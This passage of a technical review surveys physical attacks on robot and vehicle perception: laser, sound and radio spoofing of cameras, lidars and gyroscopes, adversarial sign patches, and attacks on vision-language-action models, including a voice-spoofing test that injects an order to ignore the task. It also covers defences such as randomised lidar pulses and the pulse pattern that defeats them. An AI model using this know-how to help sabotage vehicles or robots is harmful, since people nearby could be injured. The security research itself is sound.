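How much the attacker must know about the perception model depends on the goal. Liu and colleagues recorded video while driving towards patches designed for one detector, then ran two other detectors on the same video. Patches that hid an object worked on the other detectors in 68% to 100% of the best 50 frames. For patches that created a false object, the rate was 26% or less in five of the six combinations and 100% in the sixth.

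Attacks on vision-language-action models also began with full access to the model. According to *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a later patch attack needed only the parameters of the encoder, the part that converts an image into an internal representation. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes patches designed on one model and tested on 12 others in simulation. They exploit how these models recognise the robot's own arm, a feature that different models share. The patches designed on real images transferred about three times as well as earlier patches.

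### Working without the sensor's output

Unlike a digital attacker, who knows exactly what input the model received, someone outside a robot usually cannot see what reading their signal has produced. *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* (Tu, Rampazzi and Hei, 2022) describes this as a main barrier to continuous control.

They describe the attacked robot with the equation

Y(t) = G(X(t) + p(t)),

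where X is the undisturbed input, p the error that the signal adds, G the response of the control system and Y the resulting action of the motors. The attacker does not know p but can often observe the effects of Y, for instance by filming the robot. A program can then compare the movement with the desired one and adjust the signal. The researchers demonstrated this on a self-balancing scooter and a prototype system, without connecting to the internal electronics of either.

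Watching the robot move is an imperfect substitute for reading the sensor's output, because the attacker learns nothing until the robot has moved. A correction that takes 0.2 seconds can still help if the false rotation reverses every two seconds, but a rotation that reverses every 0.1 seconds will have changed direction twice by the time the correction arrives. A robot that does not react is also hard to interpret, because the signal may have missed the sensor or the controller may have ignored the false reading.

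### Searching over a few settings

Researchers often choose a signal by simulation before they transmit anything. Let φ be the list of settings that the attacker can adjust, such as the brightness of a lamp at successive moments. A simulated sensor S turns φ into a model input x, and a loss L measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's goal. If the simulation is differentiable, the chain rule gives

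∇_φ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL,

where J records how much each input value changes when each setting changes. The calculation starts with the same gradient as a digital attack and then adds up its effect over all the inputs that a setting influences.

In the four-input obstacle detector, for example, the gradient of the total consists of the weights 2, −3, 1 and −2. For a lamp that brightens all four inputs equally, the combined gradient is the sum of these weights, 2 − 3 + 1 − 2 = −2.

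Guo and colleagues used this method to design their light patterns, using projected gradient descent to keep the lamp between off and full power. They also averaged over possible stripe heights, a form of expectation over transformation. Sayles and colleagues fitted approximate functions to their camera to quickly simulate its response to a light signal.

An attacker who can run the model but not inspect it cannot compute its gradient, so must search by trying different settings. A grid search with ten values for each of four settings takes 10,000 trials; with 30 settings, it would take 10³⁰. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials, but works best with fewer than about 30 settings. Guo and colleagues therefore divided the light pattern into five to ten blocks for each of three colours.

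This simplification made some errors much harder to produce. In stationary tests, the gradient method made the classifier label an 80 km/h sign as a stop sign in 99.6% of frames, but the search without gradients did so in only 10.9%. For some other labels, the two methods did equally well. Even the search without gradients required a working copy of the classifier, which the attacker could query instead of a passing car.

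All these methods depend on the accuracy of the simulation. If the simulation is wrong, an optimisation program can choose settings that work only in the simulation. L-HAWK, for example, worked far better in digital tests once the simulation included ripples measured on the camera.

Measuring a signal's effect can introduce errors. If a laser would add 100 to a pixel already at 200, the pixel stops at 255, and subtracting the image without the laser from the image with it gives only 55. Liu and colleagues avoided this by measuring the laser's stripe against a black cloth.

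In Guo and colleagues' tests, the attack aimed at one chosen label succeeded in all simulated trials and in 83.2% of frames on the road, which gives a rough idea of the gap between simulation and road. Printed patterns can lose more of their effectiveness outside the laboratory. A sticker attack cited in the humanoid survey fooled a detector in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% outdoors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other agents, finds that real-world validation is still weaker than digital evaluation.

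### Practicality ratings

Xiao and colleagues rated the range, equipment cost and equipment size of published out-of-band attacks from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more practical attacks. They also recorded whether the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the sensor for each attack. The table gives the values behind the ratings for the main signal types.

| Signal | Sensor knowledge needed | Longest demonstrated range | Equipment cost | Equipment size |
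|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound at motion sensors | Yes | 7.7 m | Under $100 to $5,000 | Mostly backpack-sized or fixed |
| Lasers at cameras and other light sensors | No | Over 10 m | Under $100 to $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed |
| Radio waves | Yes | Often 10 cm or less, but over 10 m in one case | Often over $10,000 | Mostly fixed |
| Interference through cables | Yes | Over 10 m | $100 to over $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed |

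The lowest cost and the longest range in a table row may come from different experiments. A hand-held laser may also need a fixed mount to stay on a distant target. The ratings exclude imitated lidar pulses because those are in-band signals.

A maximum demonstrated range means only that an attack had some effect at that distance with a particular device and target. The attack may rarely succeed there, and it may not work on a moving robot. It may also work from farther away, since researchers may have stopped at the end of a room or at the highest power they could safely use. The figure can also refer to only one part of an attack, such as L-HAWK's laser, which was much farther from the car than the patch.

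*SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) instead rated most lidar attacks by the lidar's measuring range, commonly up to 100 metres. The 110-metre attack by Sato and colleagues later showed that this range was possible, but only with new equipment for finding and tracking the lidar.

A short range also limits an attacker less when people can walk past the robot. *GhostTac* (2026), which describes short-range interference with touch sensors, suggests that an attacker could carry the interfering device past a hospital robot in a bag or hide it nearby.

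### Attacks that need little control

Attackers who only want to disrupt a robot can avoid many of these difficulties. Blinding a camera with steady light requires no optimisation, knowledge of the model or exact timing. Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a lidar that varies its pulse timing, without synchronising their laser to the lidar. In these respects, such attacks are easier than digital adversarial examples, and they do not require breaking into the robot's computer.

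Learned robot controllers can be vulnerable to equally simple signals. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that an ordinary spotlight easily disrupted SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, in simulated handling tasks. Distance and daylight do not weaken a simulated lamp, and they might have little effect on a real one inside a workshop. Crude signals can also fail, as the random stripes on the stop sign did.

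Poor timing also matters less to an attacker who needs only a brief error. As clocks drift, an unsynchronised signal passes through many alignments with the sensor, some of which may produce the error by chance. Sato and colleagues note that a false obstacle may be dangerous even if it appears in only a few frames, whereas an attacker must keep a real one hidden for several frames in a row.

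## From a false reading to a wrong movement

Making a detector miss a stop sign is a component-level success for an attacker. A system-level success means that the whole robot acts wrongly, for example by driving past the sign. Before the detector's error can affect the robot's movement, it passes through the software that tracks objects over time, the step that combines readings from several sensors, and the controller. Each of these can reduce or enlarge the error.

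### Feedback, oscillation and bias

Suppose a delivery robot has to drive straight ahead. It adds up its gyroscope's readings to estimate its heading, then turns to bring that estimate back to zero. If θ is the true heading and E is the error that false readings have added to the estimate, then

dθ/dt = −K(θ + E),

where K sets the strength of the correction. With K at 1 per second, an estimated heading of 10 degrees makes the robot turn back at 10 degrees per second.

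A constant false rotation of b degrees per second makes E grow steadily, as bt. The robot steers against this growing error, and after the first few seconds its true heading is

θ ≈ −bt + b/K.

If b is 0.5 degrees per second, the robot is 29.5 degrees off course after a minute, while its heading estimate is only 0.5 degrees from zero. If it is moving at one metre per second, it has drifted about 15 metres to the side by then.

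A false rotation that oscillates at f hertz, with a peak of A degrees per second, makes the true heading swing in each direction by

A/(2πf) · K/√(K² + (2πf)²).

Fast oscillations in a false reading move the robot less than slow ones for two reasons. Adding up the readings cancels most of each cycle, and the robot turns too slowly to follow what remains. At high frequencies, each effect roughly halves the robot's swing when the frequency doubles, so together they cut it to about a quarter.

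| False rotation rate | Effect on the true heading |
|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 degrees per second | 29.5 degrees off after a minute, and growing |
| Oscillation at 5 Hz, peak of 50 degrees per second | Swings 0.05 degrees each way |
| Oscillation at 0.1 Hz, peak of 5 degrees per second | Swings 6.7 degrees each way |

The 5 Hz oscillation peaks at 100 times the strength of the constant bias but hardly moves the robot.

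Sound can crash a drone by making its gyroscope oscillate, as happened to one of the drones that Son and colleagues tested. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers are immune to most such oscillations above about 5 Hz, which is too broad. The formula above assumes that the motors can carry out every command, but a strong oscillation can drive a motor to its limit, leaving it no capacity to correct the drone's real motion.

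Xiao and colleagues also say that the errors from a falsified gyroscope grow exponentially. In the example, a constant bias makes the errors grow more slowly than that. The heading error grows in proportion to time, and the sideways drift at first grows with the square of time. Exponential growth is more likely in an unstable machine, such as a balancing robot, which falls faster the further it leans.

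In all these cases, the controller does harm by correcting an error that does not exist. The gripper failed in the same way when it crushed a box because a hidden magnet had lowered its force reading.

### When one sensor dominates

Most robots rely on more than one sensor. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, the second drone kept flying despite the false rotation readings caused by the sound, because a magnetometer also measured its rotation. Attacking several sensors at once is difficult, and Xiao and colleagues note that even different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies.

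Sensor fusion generally gives more weight to the more precise sensors. If sensor i measures a position xᵢ with a typical error σᵢ, a standard estimate is

x̂ = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

A Kalman filter, the most common fusion method, applies this rule repeatedly and treats its own prediction as one more measurement. Many systems also reject a reading that differs from the others by more than about three times the expected difference.

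Suppose an attacker shifts a robot's satellite position reading by 5 metres. The receiver has a typical error of 1 metre, and the robot also estimates its position by lidar.

| | Lidar error 0.1 m | Lidar error 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the satellite position | 1% | 80% |
| Largest difference accepted | 3.0 m | 6.7 m |
| Is the false position accepted? | No | Yes |
| Error in the fused position if accepted | 0.05 m | 4 m |

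The false position passes the robot's check and determines most of its position estimate when the lidar is uncertain, for instance on a road with few landmarks. Greater lidar uncertainty both loosens the check and gives the false position more weight. If the lidar is precise, the robot rejects the same false position, and would hardly have moved even if it had accepted it.

According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers have shown that false satellite signals can take over the position estimate in a system for driverless cars that combines satellite positioning, lidar and an inertial measurement unit. This happened when the lidar and inertial measurements were uncertain, because the system then relied mainly on the satellite position. Other researchers found a similar weakness in a system that estimates tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Sensor fusion therefore protects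 a robot best where all its sensors work well, and an attacker can wait until the robot reaches a place where some do not.

### Stop signs in a full driving system

A driving system's tracker links detections from successive camera images and keeps an object in memory through short gaps, so the system does not react to each image separately. Baidu's Apollo, for example, starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If an attack hides a tracked sign in 70% of images at random, the chance that the detector misses it in six given consecutive images is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. One research tracker drops an object only after 40 consecutive misses, for which the chance is less than one in a million.

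In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested how this affects published attacks. They printed full-sized stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A driving simulator randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard controllers for speed and steering.

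The simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The best attack had a component-level success rate of 71.2%, against the YOLO v2 detector, and the average across five attack-detector pairs was about 45%.

The detection rates for YOLO v2 show how misleading the 71.2% is.

| Distance | Plain sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
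| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the share of images in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over nine ranges. In five of those ranges, the detector missed the plain sign too. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

The attack did work within 10 metres, but by then it was too late. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

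d = v²/(2a)

to stop. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. An attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car has come closer than that. After that point, detecting the sign can no longer prevent a violation.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier researchers had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes equally, but an approaching car's camera records the sign as small in most images. The sign's height in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of images in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attacks used this distribution and covered only distances from the braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector normally detects the sign.

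With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of simulated runs on average, up from none without them. One change alone raised the rate to only 20%, and the other alone to 28%. The usual measure, the component-level success rate averaged over all distances, rose only from 55% to 74%. This modest improvement had a large effect on violations because it came at the distances that mattered.

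The original finding of no violations also depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 mph with gentle braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, it caused none with either system's settings. A printed T-shirt, an existing attack on pedestrian detection, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs even before the redesign.

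The simulation may have underestimated the original attacks. It dropped detections independently, but real misses probably come in clusters because successive images look similar. A tracker loses an object more easily when the misses are consecutive. On the other hand, the attackers knew the detector's parameters and the car relied on a single camera, which made the attacks easier. The detectors are also several years old, so the study is better evidence about how driving systems filter errors than about current detectors.

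### Sign recognition in commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car past altered, printed speed-limit signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. They had no knowledge of the car's sign-recognition software. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The car either registered the wrong speed limit or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. The researchers did not expect the second effect and could not explain it.

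The 40% applies only to carefully selected signs. The team had displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and tested the photographs on a classifier that had not been used to design them. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the angles at which it recognised the original sign, and the team chose which of these to print.

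In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the stop-sign simulation, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published attacks, each designed on two openly available detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

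Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. That is a success rate of 6.7%, whereas the original studies reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the one they were designed for. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition.

The original results did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle with it. One of the two successful attacks had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

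Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests were also run in sunshine at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, instead of 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its software had far more images in which to find the sign.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains much of the resistance. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only when they passed its location. An ordinary tracker keeps an object for only a few seconds.

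Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability f on each. If the chances are independent, then

P(hide) = fᵐ and P(create) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

A hiding attack has to work every time, but a false sign has to register only once, so with f at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false sign succeeds 97%.

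The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measured detection rates. Even for attackers who know the detector's parameters, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. For one research team's attacks, the calculation gave a success rate of 45% for hiding a stop sign but 88% for creating a false one. The researchers did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

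Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car fooled by two attacks does remember stop signs. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered at least as much. Selecting signs carefully, as Morgulis and colleagues did, might also have found more that worked.

Both studies measured what the car recognised, not how it moved. When a car that only displays speed limits misses a sign, the driver loses a reminder. The same error could have worse consequences in a car that adjusts its speed automatically.

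### Steering errors on a small robot

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026), Nguyen, Lee and Husain traced errors one stage further, to the steering command. Their wheeled robot used a neural network to find the point on the road ahead that it should steer towards. They tested each attack in ten 13-second runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

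The table shows the average change in the steering value, in the robot's own units, and the loss of frame rate.

| Interference | Steering change | Frame rate lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed images | 0.067 | 75% |
| Random noise added in software | 0.196 | 1% |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.272 | 21% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | None |
| Iterative gradient attack | 0.419 | 69% |
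| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | 0.3% |

The projected lines were the only attack that passed through the camera. They disturbed the steering as much as the one-step digital attack did, but required no optimisation or access to the robot's software. The network had learned to follow lane lines, so it followed the projected ones too.

Calculating the iterative attack's perturbation on the robot's own computer increased the processing time 35-fold and cut the frame rate to less than a third of its usual level, a side effect that a test on stored images would not reveal. The slowdown probably explains little of the steering error, since delaying the images reduced the frame rate even more but hardly changed the steering.

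Random noise caused almost three-quarters as much steering change as the one-step attack, a much smaller gap than the one between random and worst-case noise described earlier. But these digital perturbations were large, since the limit allowed each colour value to change by about 57 brightness levels out of 255. The iterative attack started from random noise within the same limit, and its ten steps could then move each value by only a tenth of that limit. The results therefore do not show how a robot responds to the faint perturbations that researchers usually mean by adversarial examples.

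The robot had one camera and no other sensor to check it against. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the robot's actual path, so it is unclear how often a disturbed command took it off the road. The lidar attack by Sato and colleagues, however, ended with a small vehicle driving into an inflatable car.

### Eight attacks on robot arms

Vision-language-action models have no separate tracker or planner to limit the effect of an error, so even rare mistakes matter in a long task. If each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake that a robot arm cannot recover from, the arm will complete about 37% of 100-action tasks but only about 5% of 300-action tasks.

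The most extensive test of physical interference with these models is *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, November 2025). It covers eight attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones:

- **Laser blinding** overwhelms the camera with light.
- **Light projection** adds a false image to the scene or the lens.
- **Laser stripes** exploit the rolling shutter.
- **Radio stripes** result from lost rows of image data.
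- **Radio truncation** removes part of the image and joins the rest together wrongly.
- **Ultrasonic blur** acts through the camera's image stabilisation.
- **Voice jamming** drowns out the spoken instruction with ultrasound that people cannot hear.
- **Voice spoofing** uses ultrasound or a laser to add a false instruction.

The researchers tested four models: OpenVLA, a later version called OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. They first used LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of tasks for a robot arm. One set varies the positions of objects, one the objects themselves, one the goal and one the length of the task. The researchers added the effects of the camera attacks to the simulated images at three strengths. For voice jamming, they replaced the instruction with the word "None", and for spoofing, they added an order to ignore the instruction and not move.

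They then attacked a real robot arm, a Franka Panda. It had one camera facing the table, another on its gripper, and a microphone connected to speech-recognition software. Its task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack, using settings chosen in simulation.

The first figure in each cell below is the share of simulated tasks completed under full-strength camera attacks, averaged over the four sets. The second is the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm.

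| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Radio stripes | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Radio truncation | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
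| Voice jamming | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| Voice spoofing | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

In simulation, OpenVLA was by far the most fragile model under camera attacks. Lu and colleagues attribute the other models' greater resistance partly to their use of several cameras. OpenVLA-OFT also receives the arm's position as an input. Long tasks were usually the most vulnerable. Under strong laser stripes, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 52% of the long tasks, compared with 90% to 95% of the tasks in the three other sets.

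Spoofing worked best on OpenVLA-OFT, the model that follows instructions most closely. It has a component that uses the instruction to adjust how it processes images, and the false order stopped it almost every time. The two π0 models mostly kept doing the task.

When the real arm failed, the gripper opened and dropped the block, or the arm hit objects or the table, picked up the wrong object, or moved erratically. These are system-level failures caused by attacks that passed through real sensors, which few earlier tests of these models had shown.

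### Simulation and the real arm

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulation and the real arm, which is fair for the voice attacks. The eight pairs of figures agree closely if one allows for OpenVLA's poor performance on the arm without an attack. In both settings, for example, OpenVLA-OFT withstood jamming better than the other models and was the most vulnerable to spoofing.

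Under the camera attacks, by contrast, the models succeeded far less often on the real arm than in simulation. Under strong simulated light projection, OpenVLA-OFT completed between 81% and 98% of tasks, depending on the set, but it succeeded in only one of ten trials on the real arm. The three sturdier models completed about 74% of simulated tasks on average across the six camera attacks at full strength. On the arm, they succeeded in 12 of 180 trials, and π0 accounted for 11 of those successes. π0-fast did as well as π0 in simulation but failed in all 60 of its trials on the arm.

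Chance does not explain a gap this large. OpenVLA-OFT completed 8 of 10 trials without an attack. Even if its true success rate were only 50%, it would succeed at most once in ten trials only about 1% of the time. Strong attacks made the models worse in both settings, but the size of the drop differed, and often so did the attacks a model could withstand.

The results from simulation and the real arm are not directly comparable. The simulated tasks varied widely, while the arm had only one task. The arm's models had trained on only one hour of demonstrations, and a model that has seen little variation may fail as soon as its images look unusual. Even without an attack, two of the models performed worse on the arm than in simulation.

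Memorisation may also have inflated the simulated results. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of the simulated tasks that vary the objects, because each scene in that set has only one instruction. It completed only 10% of the tasks in which the same scene can have different goals. Lu and colleagues suggest that the π0 models may have memorised how scenes, instructions and actions go together. A model that has memorised a scene well enough to complete the task without an instruction may also complete it with a badly damaged image, but memorisation would help little on a table where the block can lie anywhere.

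Attack strength is also hard to match between simulation and the real arm. In simulation, "strong" light projection means adding a picture at an opacity of 0.9. Projectors have no such setting, and the equivalent brightness depends on the room, the surface and the camera's exposure, so the real attacks may simply have been stronger.

*VLAGuard* shows that attacks can do more damage in simulation than on real robots. Its printed patches made OpenVLA fail every simulated task, but it reports an average success rate of 23% for real robots under severe patch attacks without any defence. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, however.

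### Drawing physical noise onto images

The voice attacks may have carried over so well because speech recognition turns the false order into text, so the model receives much the same input in both settings. A disturbed image is not reduced to such a simple form, and the formulas Lu and colleagues used to simulate the camera attacks leave out much of what happens in a camera.

They simulated laser blinding by blending each image I with a recorded laser pattern L:

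I' = (1 − α)I + αL,

with α at 0.9 for a strong attack. Take the pedestrian's coat and the wall from the earlier example of saturation, with values of 120 and 90. Where the laser pattern is pure white, they become 241.5 and 238.5, which still differ by three levels. A network can make use of such a difference if it extends over many pixels. A real laser that is bright enough leaves no difference at all. A weighted average of two valid images never exceeds the maximum, so this formula always leaves a tenth of the original contrast. It also conflicts with the general equation in the same paper, which adds the attacker's light to the scene instead of averaging the two.

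The simulated projection overlays a partly transparent picture at a fixed place in the image and leaves the rest unchanged. A real projector that lights the table also lights the block and the moving arm, which distort the picture and cast shadows. The gripper's camera sees the projection from a new angle with every movement, and automatic exposure may darken the rest of the image. The simulated laser stripe also stays fixed, across the middle third of the image, whereas a real one drifts unless the attacker matches the camera's timing. A model might learn to work around a disturbance that never moves.

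Researchers disagree about what the stripes from radio interference look like. In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, described earlier, a grey surface keeps its colour when a row goes missing. *Phantom Menace* sets red and blue to 2.5 times the old green value, and green to 50 less than the average of the old red and blue values. A grey pixel with red, green and blue each at 100 becomes bright purple (250, 50, 250). Purple may well be more realistic for many cameras, because their image processors amplify red and blue more than green. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of simulated tasks with this harsher version, but none of ten on the arm.

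Small physical details can matter a lot, as the ripples in L-HAWK's laser stripes did. Drawn noise is still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort, and thousands of simulated tasks can reveal patterns that ten trials cannot. Engineers have good reason to test a model on the real machine if it fails under a drawn disturbance, but they learn little about how it will behave there if it succeeds, as π0-fast did in most simulated tasks.

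To separate the causes of the gap, researchers could record the arm's camera images during a real attack, add the simulated version of the attack to clean images of the same scenes, and give both sets to the same model. If the model's commands differed between the two sets, the inaccuracy of the simulation would explain the gap. If the commands were equally wrong, the cause would be the task, the training or the way errors build up as the arm moves.

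## Defences, and why filters for ordinary noise are not enough

Engineers routinely average a robot's sensor readings, filter them and check them against other sensors. These methods work because ordinary noise has predictable properties. For example, averaging helps because the errors usually favour no particular direction, so they tend to cancel. An attacker can choose a signal that lacks the property a method relies on.

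| Method | Assumption | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Errors are independent and average to zero | Sound that causes a constant false reading |
| Filtering | Noise lies outside the useful range of frequencies | Sound that aliasing turns into a slow oscillation |
| Subtraction | Interference is the same at neighbouring detectors | A magnet a few millimetres away |
| Merging exposures | The light stays steady | Pulsed light |
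| Redundancy | Sensors fail independently | Interference through a shared cable |

### Averaging and filtering

If N readings have independent errors with a spread of σ, their average has an error of about σ/√N. A constant error stays the same however many readings the robot averages. The table shows both cases, along with two false oscillations, for a motionless gyroscope that a robot reads 100 times a second. All errors are in degrees per second.

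| Error in the readings | One reading | 1-second average | 100-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, spread of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Oscillation at 3 Hz, peak of 5 | Up to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillation at 0.1 Hz, peak of 5 | Up to 5 | Up to 4.9 | 0 |
| Constant false rotation of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The one-second average removes the 3 Hz oscillation completely only because it covers exactly three cycles. It barely weakens the 0.1 Hz oscillation, and a moving robot cannot wait 100 seconds for a better average. When the error is constant, averaging clusters the readings tightly around a wrong value. Fusion software that weights each sensor by the scatter of its readings would then rely more on this one.

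A simple low-pass filter with a cutoff frequency of f_c multiplies the strength of a wave at frequency f by

1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²).

With a cutoff of 10 Hz, this filter reduces a vibration at 1,003 Hz to 1% of its strength if it comes before the analog-to-digital converter. If the filter comes after the converter, aliasing has already turned the vibration into a 3 Hz oscillation, and 96% of it gets through. Lowering the cutoff to 1 Hz would reduce the oscillation to 32%, but the robot would then respond to its own real movements about 0.16 seconds late. Even a filter placed before the converter cannot remove the constant offset that a clipping amplifier produces.

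### Subtraction and redundancy

Magnetic touch sensors cancel interference by subtracting the readings of neighbouring detectors, which fails when the source is very close. Subtraction can also fail when interference is the same at every detector, as it did with jammed lidars in one study. Modern lidars fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so every receiver records the same false pulses, while the true reflections differ with direction. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, cancelling the shared pattern left some false pulses and wrongly marked many other signals as attacks.

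The researchers instead trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each moment of the returning light as background, a true reflection or an attack pulse. The software blanks out the attack pulses before it looks for the strongest reflection. Although the network learned only from synthetic data, it recovered 92% of the vehicles that real jamming had hidden in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

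This defence needs data that lidars normally discard. One scan might cover 32 × 1,800 directions with 800 time steps in each, or about 46 million values, compared with 57,600 points in the finished point cloud. The network also relies partly on attack pulses being stronger and more uniform than reflections. An attacker could try weaker pulses, though these would hide less of the scene.

Redundancy protects a robot well against ordinary faults. If each of three sensors fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more fail at once about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote is nearly always right. But if one signal disturbs all three, the vote is wrong whenever the attacker transmits. Xiao and colleagues note that interference injected through a cable can spread to every redundant sensor. Trippel and colleagues found that two copies of the same accelerometer behaved alike when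 exposed to sound, so identical motion sensors also share a weakness to it.

Using different models of motion sensor helps, because they usually resonate at different frequencies. However, adding sensors to a drone means changing its circuit board and flight software. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several moving parts with different resonances into a single accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working during an attack.

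### Shielding and better components

Xiao and colleagues also rated defences by their cost, their effect on normal use and the upkeep they need. The last column of the table lists signals that can still get past each defence.

| Defence | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters | Medium | Medium | High | False signals in the useful range |
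| Shielding | Medium | Medium | Medium | Signals that enter the way true ones do |
| Random sampling or pulses | Low | Medium | Low | Constant offsets and floods of pulses |
| Anomaly detection | Medium | Medium | High | Small, steady errors |
| Extra sensors | High | High | High | Signals that reach every sensor |

Shielding works best against signals the sensor does not need. Foam can muffle sound around a gyroscope, and a metal enclosure can block radio waves. But Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can shield a lidar from laser light, because it has to receive the reflections of its own pulses. Designers can only narrow the directions, times and wavelengths it accepts. A lidar that accepts reflections for 1.33 microseconds after each pulse can measure distances up to 200 metres. Halving that time gives false pulses half as long to arrive, but it also halves the range. A colour filter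 does not stop a laser of the lidar's own wavelength.

Better components can remove some weaknesses. An amplifier with a wider range is harder to drive into clipping, and a redesigned gyroscope could resonate at frequencies that matter less. Yan and colleagues note that such improvements usually raise production costs. A cheaper option is to add a microphone to detect sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency. It can warn the robot not to rely on the gyroscope's readings, though it does not correct them.

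### Random sampling and random pulses

Because of aliasing, a sound at 1,000 Hz causes a constant error in a sensor that takes exactly 100 readings a second, and averaging cannot remove it. If the sensor delays each reading by a random time of up to one millisecond, a full cycle of the sound, it samples the vibration at random points in its cycle and the error becomes random noise. For a vibration with peak A, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.71A, which averaging 100 readings reduces to 0.07A.

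Another method averages two readings taken half a vibration period apart, so that the errors the vibration causes in them cancel. With readings 0.5 milliseconds apart, a vibration at 1,000 Hz cancels exactly and one at 1,003 Hz falls to 0.5% of its amplitude. The designer has to know the sensor's resonant frequency, and the sensor has to take twice as many readings.

Both methods fail when the amplifier clips, because clipping produces an offset that is the same whenever the sensor takes a reading. Random sampling also leaves noise in each reading, so a loud enough sound could still crash a drone whose controller has to react before it can average many readings.

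Lidars can randomise the pulses they send. Nagata and colleagues recommend this against their own attack on lidar positioning, which requires knowing the order in which the lidar scans. A flood of pulses can still hide real objects from a lidar with random timing, so some lidars send pulses in pairs and accept only pairs with the right interval between them. But if the lidar accepts any interval within a tolerance τ of the correct one, an attacker can always produce an acceptable pair by sending a pulse every 2τ.

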